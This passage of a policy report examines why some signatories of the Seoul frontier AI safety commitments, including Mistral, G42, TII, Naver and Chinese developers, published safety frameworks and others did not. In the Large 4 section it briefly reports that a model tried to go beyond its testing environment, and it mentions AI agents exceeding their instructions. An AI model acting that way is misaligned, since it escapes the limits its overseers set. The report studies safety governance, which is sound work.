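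Inflection said the standards that could stop a launch covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content "among others". They included no stated threshold for severe risk and no point at which training would stop. Much of the policy was specific to one product, a personal AI meant to keep people company for years, and Inflection had brought in mental health professionals to test how the model handled difficult conversations.

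In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and much of its staff. Inflection turned from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to businesses. Two months later it signed the Seoul commitments.

By the time the company signed in May 2024, it had lost many of the people who could have turned its policy into a framework, which fits the capacity explanation. It had also given up the product and ambitions that the policy served, which fits the business-model explanation. Because one event caused both changes, the case cannot separate the two explanations, but it does show that capacity can fall as well as grow. The remaining managers knew when they signed that their colleagues had gone, so the departures explain the missing framework better than they explain the signature.

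Inflection's case also shows the risk of reading too much into what companies leave out. In its 2023 policy, Inflection described restrictions on access to data and code, and said it could not disclose all its measures for security reasons. Wang and colleagues gave Inflection zero for protecting its models, but they note that a zero means only that their search found insufficient public evidence, and that companies may do more than they disclose. The same caution applies to the signatories with no framework, but less strongly, because the Seoul commitments asked them to publish one.

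The public lists do not explain the motives of the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI or MiniMax. METR gives no reasons, and a company's inclusion on its list is consistent with every explanation.

Z.ai has put a little more on record by answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute's reviewers criticised it for deferring entirely to government guidance, calling this "complete passivity". The criticism concerns Z.ai's plans for very advanced AI, and the institute repeats it word for word for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. So although it seems to fit the home-government explanation, it is closer to a general judgement of Chinese developers than to Z.ai's own account of why it has no framework.

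### Mistral's last place

Mistral, the best-known French AI developer, has said more in public than any other company without a framework. It spoke when the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July, included it for the first time and ranked it ninth out of nine.

The institute chooses companies mainly by how their models rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by whether they are still investing in frontier models. It also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral may have been included partly because it is European. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven researchers and governance experts then graded the companies. Each reviewer graded the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged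 the six domain scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

The table gives the results for Mistral and for three Chinese developers that also release open-weight models.

| Domain | What the reviewers looked at | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws | F | F | F | F |
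| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, incidents, military use | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | How a company identifies, measures, treats and governs risks | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | Strategy and research for controlling very advanced AI | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | F | D- | F | F |
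| Information sharing | Openness about models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, public policy | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score | | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

In an AFP report carried by La Gazette France, Mistral argued that the institute had designed its criteria for closed models and that the ranking "penalises open-weight models". It said that companies that download such a model decide how to adjust and deploy it and can build the safety controls they need. Mistral added that it complies with the EU AI Act. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he had expected Mistral to do more. He said the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that, unlike most companies, it had not even answered the questionnaire.

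The objection has some merit. One indicator is whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (training it a little further). Another is whether the developer marks the model's output so that others can recognise it. A developer can do little about either once people have the model on their own machines. The ranking is also consistent with the objection, since the four open-weight developers in the table took four of the bottom five places.

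It does not explain why Mistral finished below the other three. The widest gap is in current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- and Mistral an F. Reviewers found that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the others on safety benchmarks, and that Alibaba Cloud did better than they had expected. Mistral's customers can add their own controls, but so can Alibaba's. Mistral also began offering customers a Z.ai model in August 2026, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

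Most of the other indicators do not depend on who holds the model. Any developer can publish the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, protect whistleblowers, or write a safety framework, so Mistral's failing grades in these domains need another explanation. The margin over DeepSeek was small, though, and the two companies' letter grades differ in only one domain.

The institute's own views also deserve some suspicion. It campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and another is whether the company's leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks. A company that believes such risks are imaginary will lose marks for its opinion. But both indicators belong to information sharing, the only domain where Mistral scored better than an F.

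Tegmark's remark about the questionnaire is accurate by a narrow margin, since five of the nine companies answered and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Still, Z.ai, an open-weight developer, answered the survey's nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Mistral could have used them to explain to the people grading it what safety work looks like for a company that gives its models away.

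Mistral's claim that it complies with the EU AI Act is a separate defence. The Seoul commitments asked companies to publish a framework, and a company can obey a law without doing so. Mistral could therefore comply with the Act and still not have kept its commitment.

### Controls after release

The dispute over grades reflects a disagreement about who should make an open-weight model safe. Mistral assigns that responsibility to the customer. This is reasonable for a bank that wants a chatbot to stay polite and keep its clients' data private. It works badly for severe risks, because someone who downloads a model to plan an attack will not add controls to it. For those risks, the developer's last chance to act is before release.

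Mistral presented its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026, calling it state of the art among open models for cybersecurity, and released it for anyone to download three weeks later. According to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, said that after a release "it's impossible to contain access". He regards this as a protection for users, because no supplier can cut them off, and he said he would not be comfortable in a world without open models.

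Mistral also did some of the work a framework would describe. Before the release, it promised cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions so that they could test what the model could do. Stock told Reuters, in the report that CNA carried, that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had expected and prevented this.

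By October 2026, Mistral had some evaluation capacity and had arranged some outside help. This weakens the argument that a lack of capacity explains why the company still had nothing to publish that year. It proves little about February 2025, when Mistral was younger and may have had nobody to run such tests.

### The chief executive on extreme risk

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, rejects the premise of much of this work. When Large 4 appeared, American executives had just warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and CNA reports that he dismissed their arguments as self-serving. According to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), he told France Inter radio that week that he blamed poor design and supervision for recent incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. He argued that AI remains software and that its operators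 can switch it off. He said the main risk is that two or three companies will control the technology, and that some large companies have an incentive to stress its dangers because the resulting rules would limit competition.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had made the charge more sharply to CNBC in September, when he described the American safety debate as a cover for rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). A French account, *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*, adds that he wants companies to concentrate on systems that can contain and monitor AI agents.

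If he is right that bad design and supervision caused the incidents, customers have good reason to ask how Mistral designs and supervises its own models, and a safety framework is a place to explain it. The Seoul commitments don't require a company to believe that machines will escape human control. A company that doubts this can still set a threshold for help with biological weapons. The point about switching AI off also applies less to Mistral than to its closed rivals, because people who download a model run it themselves.

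Mensch's scepticism predates the missed deadline. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, he told the New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, was "about creating God", and that he believed in neither God nor AGI (Al-Sibai, *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God*). In February 2026 he called extreme risks science fiction and a calculated diversion, and said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε*, 2026).

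Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, sounded different from Mensch in May 2026, when he said that AGI or superintelligence would probably arrive very soon and that Europe must have access to it. tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi* reports this alongside Mensch's own view that Europe must develop such systems for its security. A company that expects superintelligence soon will find it harder to dismiss the dangers as too remote to justify a short safety framework, though it may still believe that superintelligence will be safe.

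### Convenient reasons

Mensch suspects his rivals of raising alarms because alarms are good for business, but he can be suspected of a similar motive. A company with no safety framework benefits if people think severe risks are fiction, and a company that gives its models away benefits if people think customers should handle safety. These motives do not make either claim false, just as OpenAI's interests do not make its warnings false.

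A convenient reason is weak evidence of a developer's real motive. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that open weights were Mistral's real obstacle and that they were an excuse. If Mistral would mention open weights 90 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent of the time in the second, hearing the reason should raise the observer's confidence that they were the real obstacle only from 50 to about 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give a similar result.

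Mistral brought up open weights in July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, to dispute a ranking, and Mensch's remarks were about his competitors. Neither was an explanation of why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Outsiders who treat them as the reason are making that inference themselves.

If open weights made a framework hard to write, open-weight developers would tend not to have one. By the institute's count, none of the four in the table had published a framework, while the other five companies in the index had. This fits Mistral's explanation better than the grades do. However, three of the four are Chinese, so their home country could explain the pattern just as well, and Meta's record is evidence against Mistral's explanation.

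Stock told reporters that Mistral could not control access to a model it was promoting for its skill in cybersecurity. That loss of control is why a safety framework is awkward for an open-weight developer. He had no need to say this, and it did not help his company, so his remark is better evidence for the business-model explanation than anything Mistral told AFP in its own defence.

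## Companies that share a home government

Mistral is the only French signatory, so its record cannot show whether French politics or open-weight models kept it from publishing. The United Arab Emirates and South Korea allow a cleaner comparison because each has two signatories, one that published a safety framework on time and one that did not. If pressure from home governments determined whether companies published on time, the two companies in each country should have behaved alike, so both pairs initially seem to be evidence against that explanation. The strength of that evidence depends on how else the companies differ and whether each government treated its two companies the same way.

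Whether companies publish also depends on what their government wants. If it neither asks for a framework nor objects to one, each company's decision will probably depend on its own circumstances. If it is hostile to frameworks, publishing puts companies at a disadvantage, so they will probably hold back once it takes office or withdraw what they have already published. If it asks for something else, such as registration or a test of its own, companies have a reason to spend their safety staff's time on that, and they will probably produce documents for the regulator.

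### G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi that runs data centres and sells AI to banks, hospitals and governments, published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. G42 presented the framework as part of its commitment to the Seoul promise, according to Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), which carried the state news agency's report.

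G42's framework relies on capability thresholds, initially two. In the wording METR reproduces, a model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or make it easier to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. The other threshold covers automating cyberattacks that could cause critical damage. The state agency also listed autonomous decision-making, but G42's own summary page includes autonomy and manipulation only as possible future additions.

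G42's framework has two scales of safeguards, each with four levels. The first covers release and rises from basic safeguards, through live monitoring and prompt filtering, to phased launches and adversarial testing. The second protects the model's trained parameters from theft and rises from almost no restriction to encryption and access that requires several people's approval. A board of four named executives oversees both scales, and G42 promised a yearly outside review and a public transparency report. METR found that the framework includes conditions for halting both release and development, but METR is not a neutral judge because it and SaferAI advised G42 on the text.

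Much of this was still a plan. G42 gave itself six months to set up the board and basic security and to define dangerous capabilities, and another six to extend its testing and monitoring. It did launch a public leaderboard at the same time, which scores models on risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon family of language models, had published no safety framework by December 2025. It is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body whose secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the president of the United Arab Emirates.

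| | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The UAE's national security adviser oversees it; Microsoft has a minority stake | A state research council runs it |
| Customers | Banks, hospitals, energy companies and governments, at home and abroad | Government and industry at home; anyone may download Falcon |
| Models | Jais, an Arabic language model, and a medical model | Falcon-H1, from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, after earlier attempts at the frontier |
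| Ambition | Large data centres running American chips | National independence in AI |
| Response to the Seoul commitments | Framework, February 2025 | Nothing |

The Emirati government runs TII, so it could have ordered the institute to publish a framework. It also has a strong hold on G42, which the national security adviser oversees, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). But G42 answers to an American shareholder as well. TII, which is under more direct state control, published no framework. Either the government did not ask for frameworks, or it asked only G42.

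The difference in models makes the business-model explanation more plausible, with reservations. In Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026), Al Bannai said that TII first competed at the frontier, then turned to smaller, specialised systems. He said that 70 or 80 percent of what companies need does not require an extremely large model. TII has since produced models with as few as 90 million parameters, which are very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. But he did not date the change, and TII signed in May 2024 as a developer of frontier AI. G42 was not a leader in model building either, as its best-known language model served Arabic speakers.

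TII's practice of releasing its models openly is not a good excuse either. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* quotes TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, calling openness "central to building AI that delivers national and global value". But G42's lowest security level explicitly allows open-source release when a model poses no significant security risk. TII could have copied G42's scheme, placed every Falcon model at that level, explained why, and continued releasing them.

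Al Bannai's remarks are also the closest thing to an official Emirati view of frameworks. He argued that the organisation that builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe, and he wanted independent reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology. "Nobody is going to slow down," he added. This is a fair criticism of any scheme in which companies choose their own thresholds, but it does not explain a missing framework, because the Seoul commitments already ask companies to describe the role of outsiders. He was also speaking twenty months after the deadline, and his interviewer pointed out that a government like his can be investor, regulator, customer and builder at once. The Emirati state publicised G42's framework through its news agency, but nothing in Al Bannai's reported remarks suggests that he wanted one from TII.

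### Did Washington press G42?

The two Emirati developers also differed in how much they depended on the United States. In April 2024, five weeks before the Seoul summit, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried that G42 was too close to the Chinese government. G42 had already said it would cut its ties to Chinese hardware suppliers, according to the Associated Press article *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42*.

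Microsoft (2024) announced that an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement would govern the partnership. Despite its name, this is a binding agreement between the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with both governments. They promised to apply "world-class best practices" to the secure and responsible development of AI, and to obey American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity.

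Microsoft wrote in a later post about its spending in the Emirates that both companies must meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. Microsoft had consulted members of both parties in Congress and changed the draft agreement in response. By September 2024 the companies were carrying out the agreement "with support and oversight by both the U.S. and UAE governments", according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024).

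The main reward was chips, which American companies need a licence to export to the Emirates. Microsoft obtained licences under the Biden administration that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 processors there, and in September 2025 the Trump administration approved 60,400 more. The assurances fit that bargain, since most concern who can access the hardware and the data. Only the phrase "responsible AI" could cover a safety framework, and Microsoft's descriptions include no thresholds for dangerous capabilities or duty to publish anything.

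G42 and Microsoft are best placed to connect the agreement with the framework, but neither has done so. G42's announcement credited the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the 2023 summit in Britain, and named Microsoft only in a list of partners that included Nvidia and AMD. Cabral's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* also traced the framework to Seoul and Bletchley. Three days later, The National (2025) reported that G42 and Microsoft had set up a foundation for responsible AI, and mentioned the framework as a separate event. Microsoft's later post covers both the agreement and the foundation under the heading of trust, but does not mention the framework.

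The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* is more informative, because the embassy in Washington wrote it to reassure Americans. It lists the assurance agreement and a system that G42 is piloting to let American officials check in real time who uses their chips. It does not list G42's framework, which the embassy would have had good reason to include if G42 had written it to satisfy Washington.

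The timing also favours the Seoul deadline as the explanation for G42's framework. It came out ten months after the agreement, in the week it was due, when the new government in Washington had little interest in such documents. But G42 must have begun writing it earlier, and pressure can work without an explicit demand. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the group had spent more than two years proving itself to American partners, and publishing a framework is an easy way to look dependable. TII had less need to reassure such partners. Its chief AI researcher told the state news agency, in WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), that Falcon shows what a developer can do without vast computing resources, although TII also runs a joint laboratory with Nvidia. American influence is therefore a plausible but undocumented motive for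 G42.

Emirati diplomacy is another possible reason G42 published. On the day it did, the UAE's president was in Paris with Emmanuel Macron to announce an investment in a one-gigawatt AI campus in France. With that much at stake in the summit's host country, the UAE government might well have wanted its leading AI company to keep its promise before the summit. G42's home government would then help explain its publication, but only through pressure on one company for one week, and again there is no direct evidence of that pressure.

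### Naver and Samsung

South Korea's government co-hosted the summit and announced the commitments jointly with Britain, so it was more publicly tied to them than any other signatory's home government. Naver, which runs the country's best-known search portal, published its safety framework early. The English-language description, Naver (2024), is dated 7 August 2024, half a year before the deadline. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called the framework the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

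Naver divided the dangers into loss of control, which it defined as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, such as the development of biochemical weapons. For loss of control, it said it would evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. It proposed the amount of computing as one indicator of performance, reasoning that larger systems usually perform better.

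For misuse, it sorted systems by their purpose and by how much they needed safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not release |

The board or its risk management committee had the final say. The sixfold rule determines only when to run a test, so it is not a risk threshold. Naver never described a measurable level of ability at which a system would move from one cell of the table to another, which is presumably why METR finds no capability thresholds in the framework. Still, Naver named severe risks and said when it would refuse to release a system, whereas Samsung's document on on-device AI does neither.

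| | Naver | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Listed company | Listed company, and a much larger one |
| Customers | Tens of millions of users of its search, shopping and other services | Buyers of phones, televisions and appliances |
| Models | HyperCLOVA X, a general-purpose language model | Models that run on the device |
| Ambition | A homegrown AI system for Korean society, and sales abroad | AI features that help to sell hardware |
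| Response to the Seoul commitments | Framework, 2024 | Substitute document, February 2025 |

Naver and Samsung shared a government that openly wanted frameworks, yet Samsung produced the weaker document despite being richer. Their business models fit this difference better than their wealth does. Naver was training a large general-purpose model and could hardly claim that the commitments were meant for other companies, while Samsung was putting small models into its own products.

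The easier Business Pledge cannot by itself explain the difference between Samsung and Naver. Samsung could also satisfy its government by keeping that pledge, but Naver had joined it too and still published a framework.

Naver's approach has since become more like Samsung's. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July 2026, is about the safety of services. It protects users, the public and the businesses around Naver's services from harm to life, physical safety or economic value, and from unjust discrimination. The framework no longer covers loss of control or mentions biochemical weapons, and it drops the quarterly evaluations, the sixfold rule and the instruction not to release. A service in the highest risk class now gets an impact assessment before launch and further evaluation afterwards.

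Judged by the new text alone, Naver would belong with IBM and Samsung among the companies with substitute documents. Naver had opened a dedicated AI Safety Center that March, so the new text does not indicate shrinking capacity.

Naver gives two business reasons for changing its safety framework: it is building AI into search and shopping, and its services now combine several models, some from other companies. Its third reason is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Naver uses the Act's category of "high-impact AI" to decide which services need the most care. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports the same three reasons from the official who presented the change. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, but the order of events suggests that a domestic law can draw a company's attention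 away from an international promise, even when the government behind the law helped to draft the promise.

### The United States after January 2025

By the end of 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with only three of the nine based elsewhere. If American companies published because the US government pressed them, the pressure should have eased on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

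Four of the nine American frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Magic, predate the January 2025 inauguration. The other five came after it. A list on METR's website dated 8 February already includes Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and Nvidia followed. Google DeepMind also kept updating its framework after the inauguration. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) is dated 4 February, and the company had reached version 3.0 by December.

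Most of the February documents must have been written largely under the previous government, so they are weak evidence of what companies would have begun under the new one. Nvidia's case is better evidence because it signed on 7 February, after the new government took office. It had no official encouragement to join and could have stayed out without anyone noticing.

Nvidia was also only weeks late, since METR's March 2025 comparison of frameworks already includes its framework. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination, and ties risk to a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it stood to lose little from rules about models. This may explain why the framework has no capability thresholds and why the company found it easy to publish.

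xAI was slower, and it was also the signatory closest to the new government, because its founder, Elon Musk, was advising the president when the deadline fell. It met the deadline with a draft, promised a revised version within three months, and finished in August 2025. The final version does contain numbers. In the passages METR reproduces, xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lies less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts what it knows when someone puts it under pressure. For cyberattacks xAI set no threshold, arguing that outside tests had placed its models below a human professional.

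xAI completed its safety framework while the US government was as unsupportive as ever, though government hostility should have made it drop the project. Binding rules were approaching in California and Europe by that summer, which may have sped up the work. Even after publishing, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and received one of three failing grades. The other two went to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one.

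The American record fits a government that disliked safety regulation but did not interfere with voluntary documents. Companies that had their own reasons to publish still did so. The two American signatories without frameworks, IBM and Inflection, had signed under a government that supported the commitments. The high number of American frameworks probably has more to do with the concentration of leading developers in the country, with their safety teams, rivals and critics nearby, than with anything officials did.

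### France and its champion

In November 2023, before the Seoul commitments existed, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. In a joint paper circulated during the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, the three governments proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first.

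Mistral, then seven months old, was on the same side. Mensch argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who advised Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned publicly for the same position. The campaign only partly succeeded, because the negotiators kept some binding duties for the most capable models.

This episode gave the French government a reason to want its national champion, Mistral, to publish a framework, though people sometimes cite it to explain why Mistral has none. In 2023 France told its neighbours that self-regulation with published documents was enough without a law, and the Seoul commitments were that kind of self-regulation. Mistral's missing framework weakens France's argument.

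France's handling of the deadline is better evidence. The frameworks were due at a summit in Mistral's home city, hosted by the French president, which gave the government an unusually easy chance to ask Mistral for its framework. France instead focused the event on investment and innovation. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the closing declaration, and the British government said it did not sufficiently address national security. Neither France nor Mistral has disclosed any request for the framework that week.

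France was therefore hostile to binding law and apparently silent about the voluntary promise. Its silence may have mattered more than silence elsewhere, because Mistral could reasonably infer from 2023 that the government would take its side in any dispute. This explanation is hard to test without a second French signatory. The Emirati pair gives some reason for caution, since TII also published nothing, though its government had not fought binding law in the same way.

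### China asked for something else

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework by December 2025, but all three faced demands from Beijing, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence opinion have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release, which includes showing that the models uphold "core socialist values". A recommended national standard of April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, from content and discrimination to service reliability. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a domestic safety pledge under a state-backed industry alliance, promising to assess models before release and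 test them throughout their life cycle. A July 2025 update to the pledge added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Official guidance names weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but Zhang and colleagues judge that the rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security.

A Chinese developer therefore does much of what a framework describes, though mostly for different risks. It tests before release and writes up the results for a regulator, but it does not have to tell the public what level of danger would make it stop. This fits the home-government explanation better than anything in the other countries does. Eight of the twenty signatories had no framework at the end of 2025, including all three Chinese companies. If chance alone had chosen the eight, all three would have been among them about 5 percent of the time (8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18). The evidence is a little weaker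 than that figure suggests, because MiniMax and 01.AI joined together at the last minute and because a search through six countries for a pattern is likely to find one somewhere.

Two facts suggest that Beijing's demands did not keep Chinese companies from publishing safety frameworks. Zhipu signed in May 2024, nine months after the registration rules took effect, so it knew about the rules and evidently thought it could meet its commitments as well. And in July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the social enterprise Concordia AI, published a framework under the same government. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release, with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The two organizations offered it as an example for Chinese developers to adopt. The three signatories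 therefore had a template in their own language, but the government had not asked them to use it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make safety frameworks compulsory for frontier developers. If regulators did so and all three companies published frameworks within a few months, that would be the strongest evidence so far for the home-government explanation.

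## What it takes to write a framework and to carry it out

Government pressure helps only if the company can respond to it. The Seoul commitments asked companies both to write a safety framework and to carry it out, and carrying it out takes far more resources. Writing one takes a few people who understand the company's models, some legal advice, and other companies' frameworks to copy from. Carrying it out takes specialists in biology and hacking, a lot of computing power, secure storage for the model's trained parameters, and managers willing to delay a release when a test goes badly. The February 2025 deadline applied to publication, so a lack of capacity, such as having nobody who can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, explains a missing framework only if it kept the company from writing one.

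### Writing the document

The four parts of a framework that Alaga and colleagues describe are all statements of method or intention. Even in the part on testing, a developer explains how it gathers evidence about its models, so it can write that part before it has gathered any. The documents are also short. The twelve published frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* total over 100 pages, or around nine pages each.

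Signatories had plenty of material to copy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks online by the end of May 2024, and in August METR published its first comparison of such policies. METR also wrote a template for companies behind the leading developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, with blanks for benchmark scores and the names of committees. The template is undated but links to a Carnegie Endowment paper from December 2024, so the current version could have been available for at most ten weeks before the deadline.

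A fuller template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), came too late for Paris. METR based the April 2025 edition on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the EU AI Act, and warned that nobody had checked it for legal compliance. METR put the template in the public domain in English, French and simplified Chinese, which suited Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. It also offers to talk to developers that are considering a framework, though it says its drafts are illustrations and not recommendations. Yet none of the four companies had published a framework by December, eight months later. If they had only been waiting for a text to adapt, at least one should have published by then.

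Outsiders can do some of the writing. Campos (2025), the founder of SaferAI, said in his talk *The EU Code of Practice* that his organisation "co-wrote" G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues, who also worked for SaferAI, say only that SaferAI "contributed to the process of writing". G42 therefore did not need all the expertise in-house, and other signatories could have looked for similar help.

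Magic, a start-up developing models that write software, had the fewest staff of any signatory whose size is on record. Data Center Dynamics' *Gen AI startup Magic partners with Google Cloud, closes $320m funding round* reports that Magic had 23 staff when it closed the $320 million round. It had raised $465 million in total, or about $20 million per employee, so it lacked staff rather than money.

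Magic's policy of July 2024 covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, biological weapons, and models that could copy themselves and fund themselves through cybercrime. For each, it describes a level of ability that would call for strong safeguards. For cyberattacks, one such level is the ability to cut by a factor of ten what it costs a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. METR finds seven of its nine common elements in the policy. The missing two are conditions for cancelling a release and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

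Magic published its safety framework before all its tests were ready. It promised to develop detailed tests, with expert advice, before deploying frontier coding models. Other small developers could have made the same promise.

Other developers may have had less reason than Magic to write a framework. On its website, Magic called automating AI research and programming "the most promising path to safe" artificial general intelligence, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Joins Magic's $320 Million Raise to Develop AI Coding*. A company that expects its own product to speed up AI research has an obvious reason to think about where that could go wrong. Magic wrote its framework with 23 people, before anyone asked it to, so a company that small can write one if it wants to.

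### Testing, guarding and acting on results

Carrying out a framework can also be cheap for a company well behind the leaders. Under METR's pre-frontier template, a developer runs only inexpensive benchmarks as long as its models trail the best general models of early 2024, score well below both those models and human experts on tests of dangerous knowledge, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. The developer publishes its scores with each release and consults an outside auditor every three to six months.

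The template also saves companies the cost of measuring human baselines, the scores people get on the tests given to models. One suggested benchmark, BioLP-bench, measures how well a model understands biological laboratory protocols. Experts scored 38.4 percent on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20 percent. A small developer can compare its model with the existing expert score without hiring biologists.

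The work grows quickly once a model crosses any of these lines. METR states the requirements in hours, weeks and qualifications, not in money, but they give a fair idea of the scale:

| Task | What METR's templates ask for |
|---|---|
| Staff | Evaluation teams that include people with a relevant doctorate or published research, experience of designing established tests, or at least three years' work in the field |
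| Computing | Long runs for AI agents, until results level off or a run costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task |
| Attacks on safeguards | Thousands of hours of expert attempts to find one method that defeats all the protections against biological misuse |
| Frequency | Full testing before each release, with lighter tests during development, for example each time effective training computation doubles |
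| Outside checks | Independent evaluators with access to a version of the model that has the fewest safeguards |

Two thousand hours is roughly one person's working year, so "thousands of hours" of attacks on a single model would take one tester several years, or a large group weeks. The rule on computing caps the price of an attempt at about what an expert would charge. That is modest for an hour-long task but expensive for hundreds of long tasks, each of which testers must repeat to get a reliable result.

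Creating new human baselines takes much more expert time than reusing existing ones. METR's example threshold for cyberattacks is a model that succeeds half the time on challenges that would take the median human expert eight hours. Someone has to time several experts to find out which challenges those are. As a hypothetical example, if five experts each attempted ten such challenges, that would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one specialist's full-time work, before anyone had tested the model.

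Testing for biological risk is harder still, because the most convincing evidence comes from trials in which people without expertise attempt safe laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without. METR's fuller template lets a developer skip the trial and presume that its model is dangerous if the model does as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had treated them as possibly dangerous. The developer saves the price of a trial but must then pay for safeguards and keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) closed. An open-weight developer that cannot afford the trial would therefore have to give up the release, which can conflict with its business.

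Security may be the most demanding item. The templates refer to a scale from the American research institute RAND, on which level 3 means protecting a model's weights against most criminals and the company's own employees. METR asks for that level before a company develops a model that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

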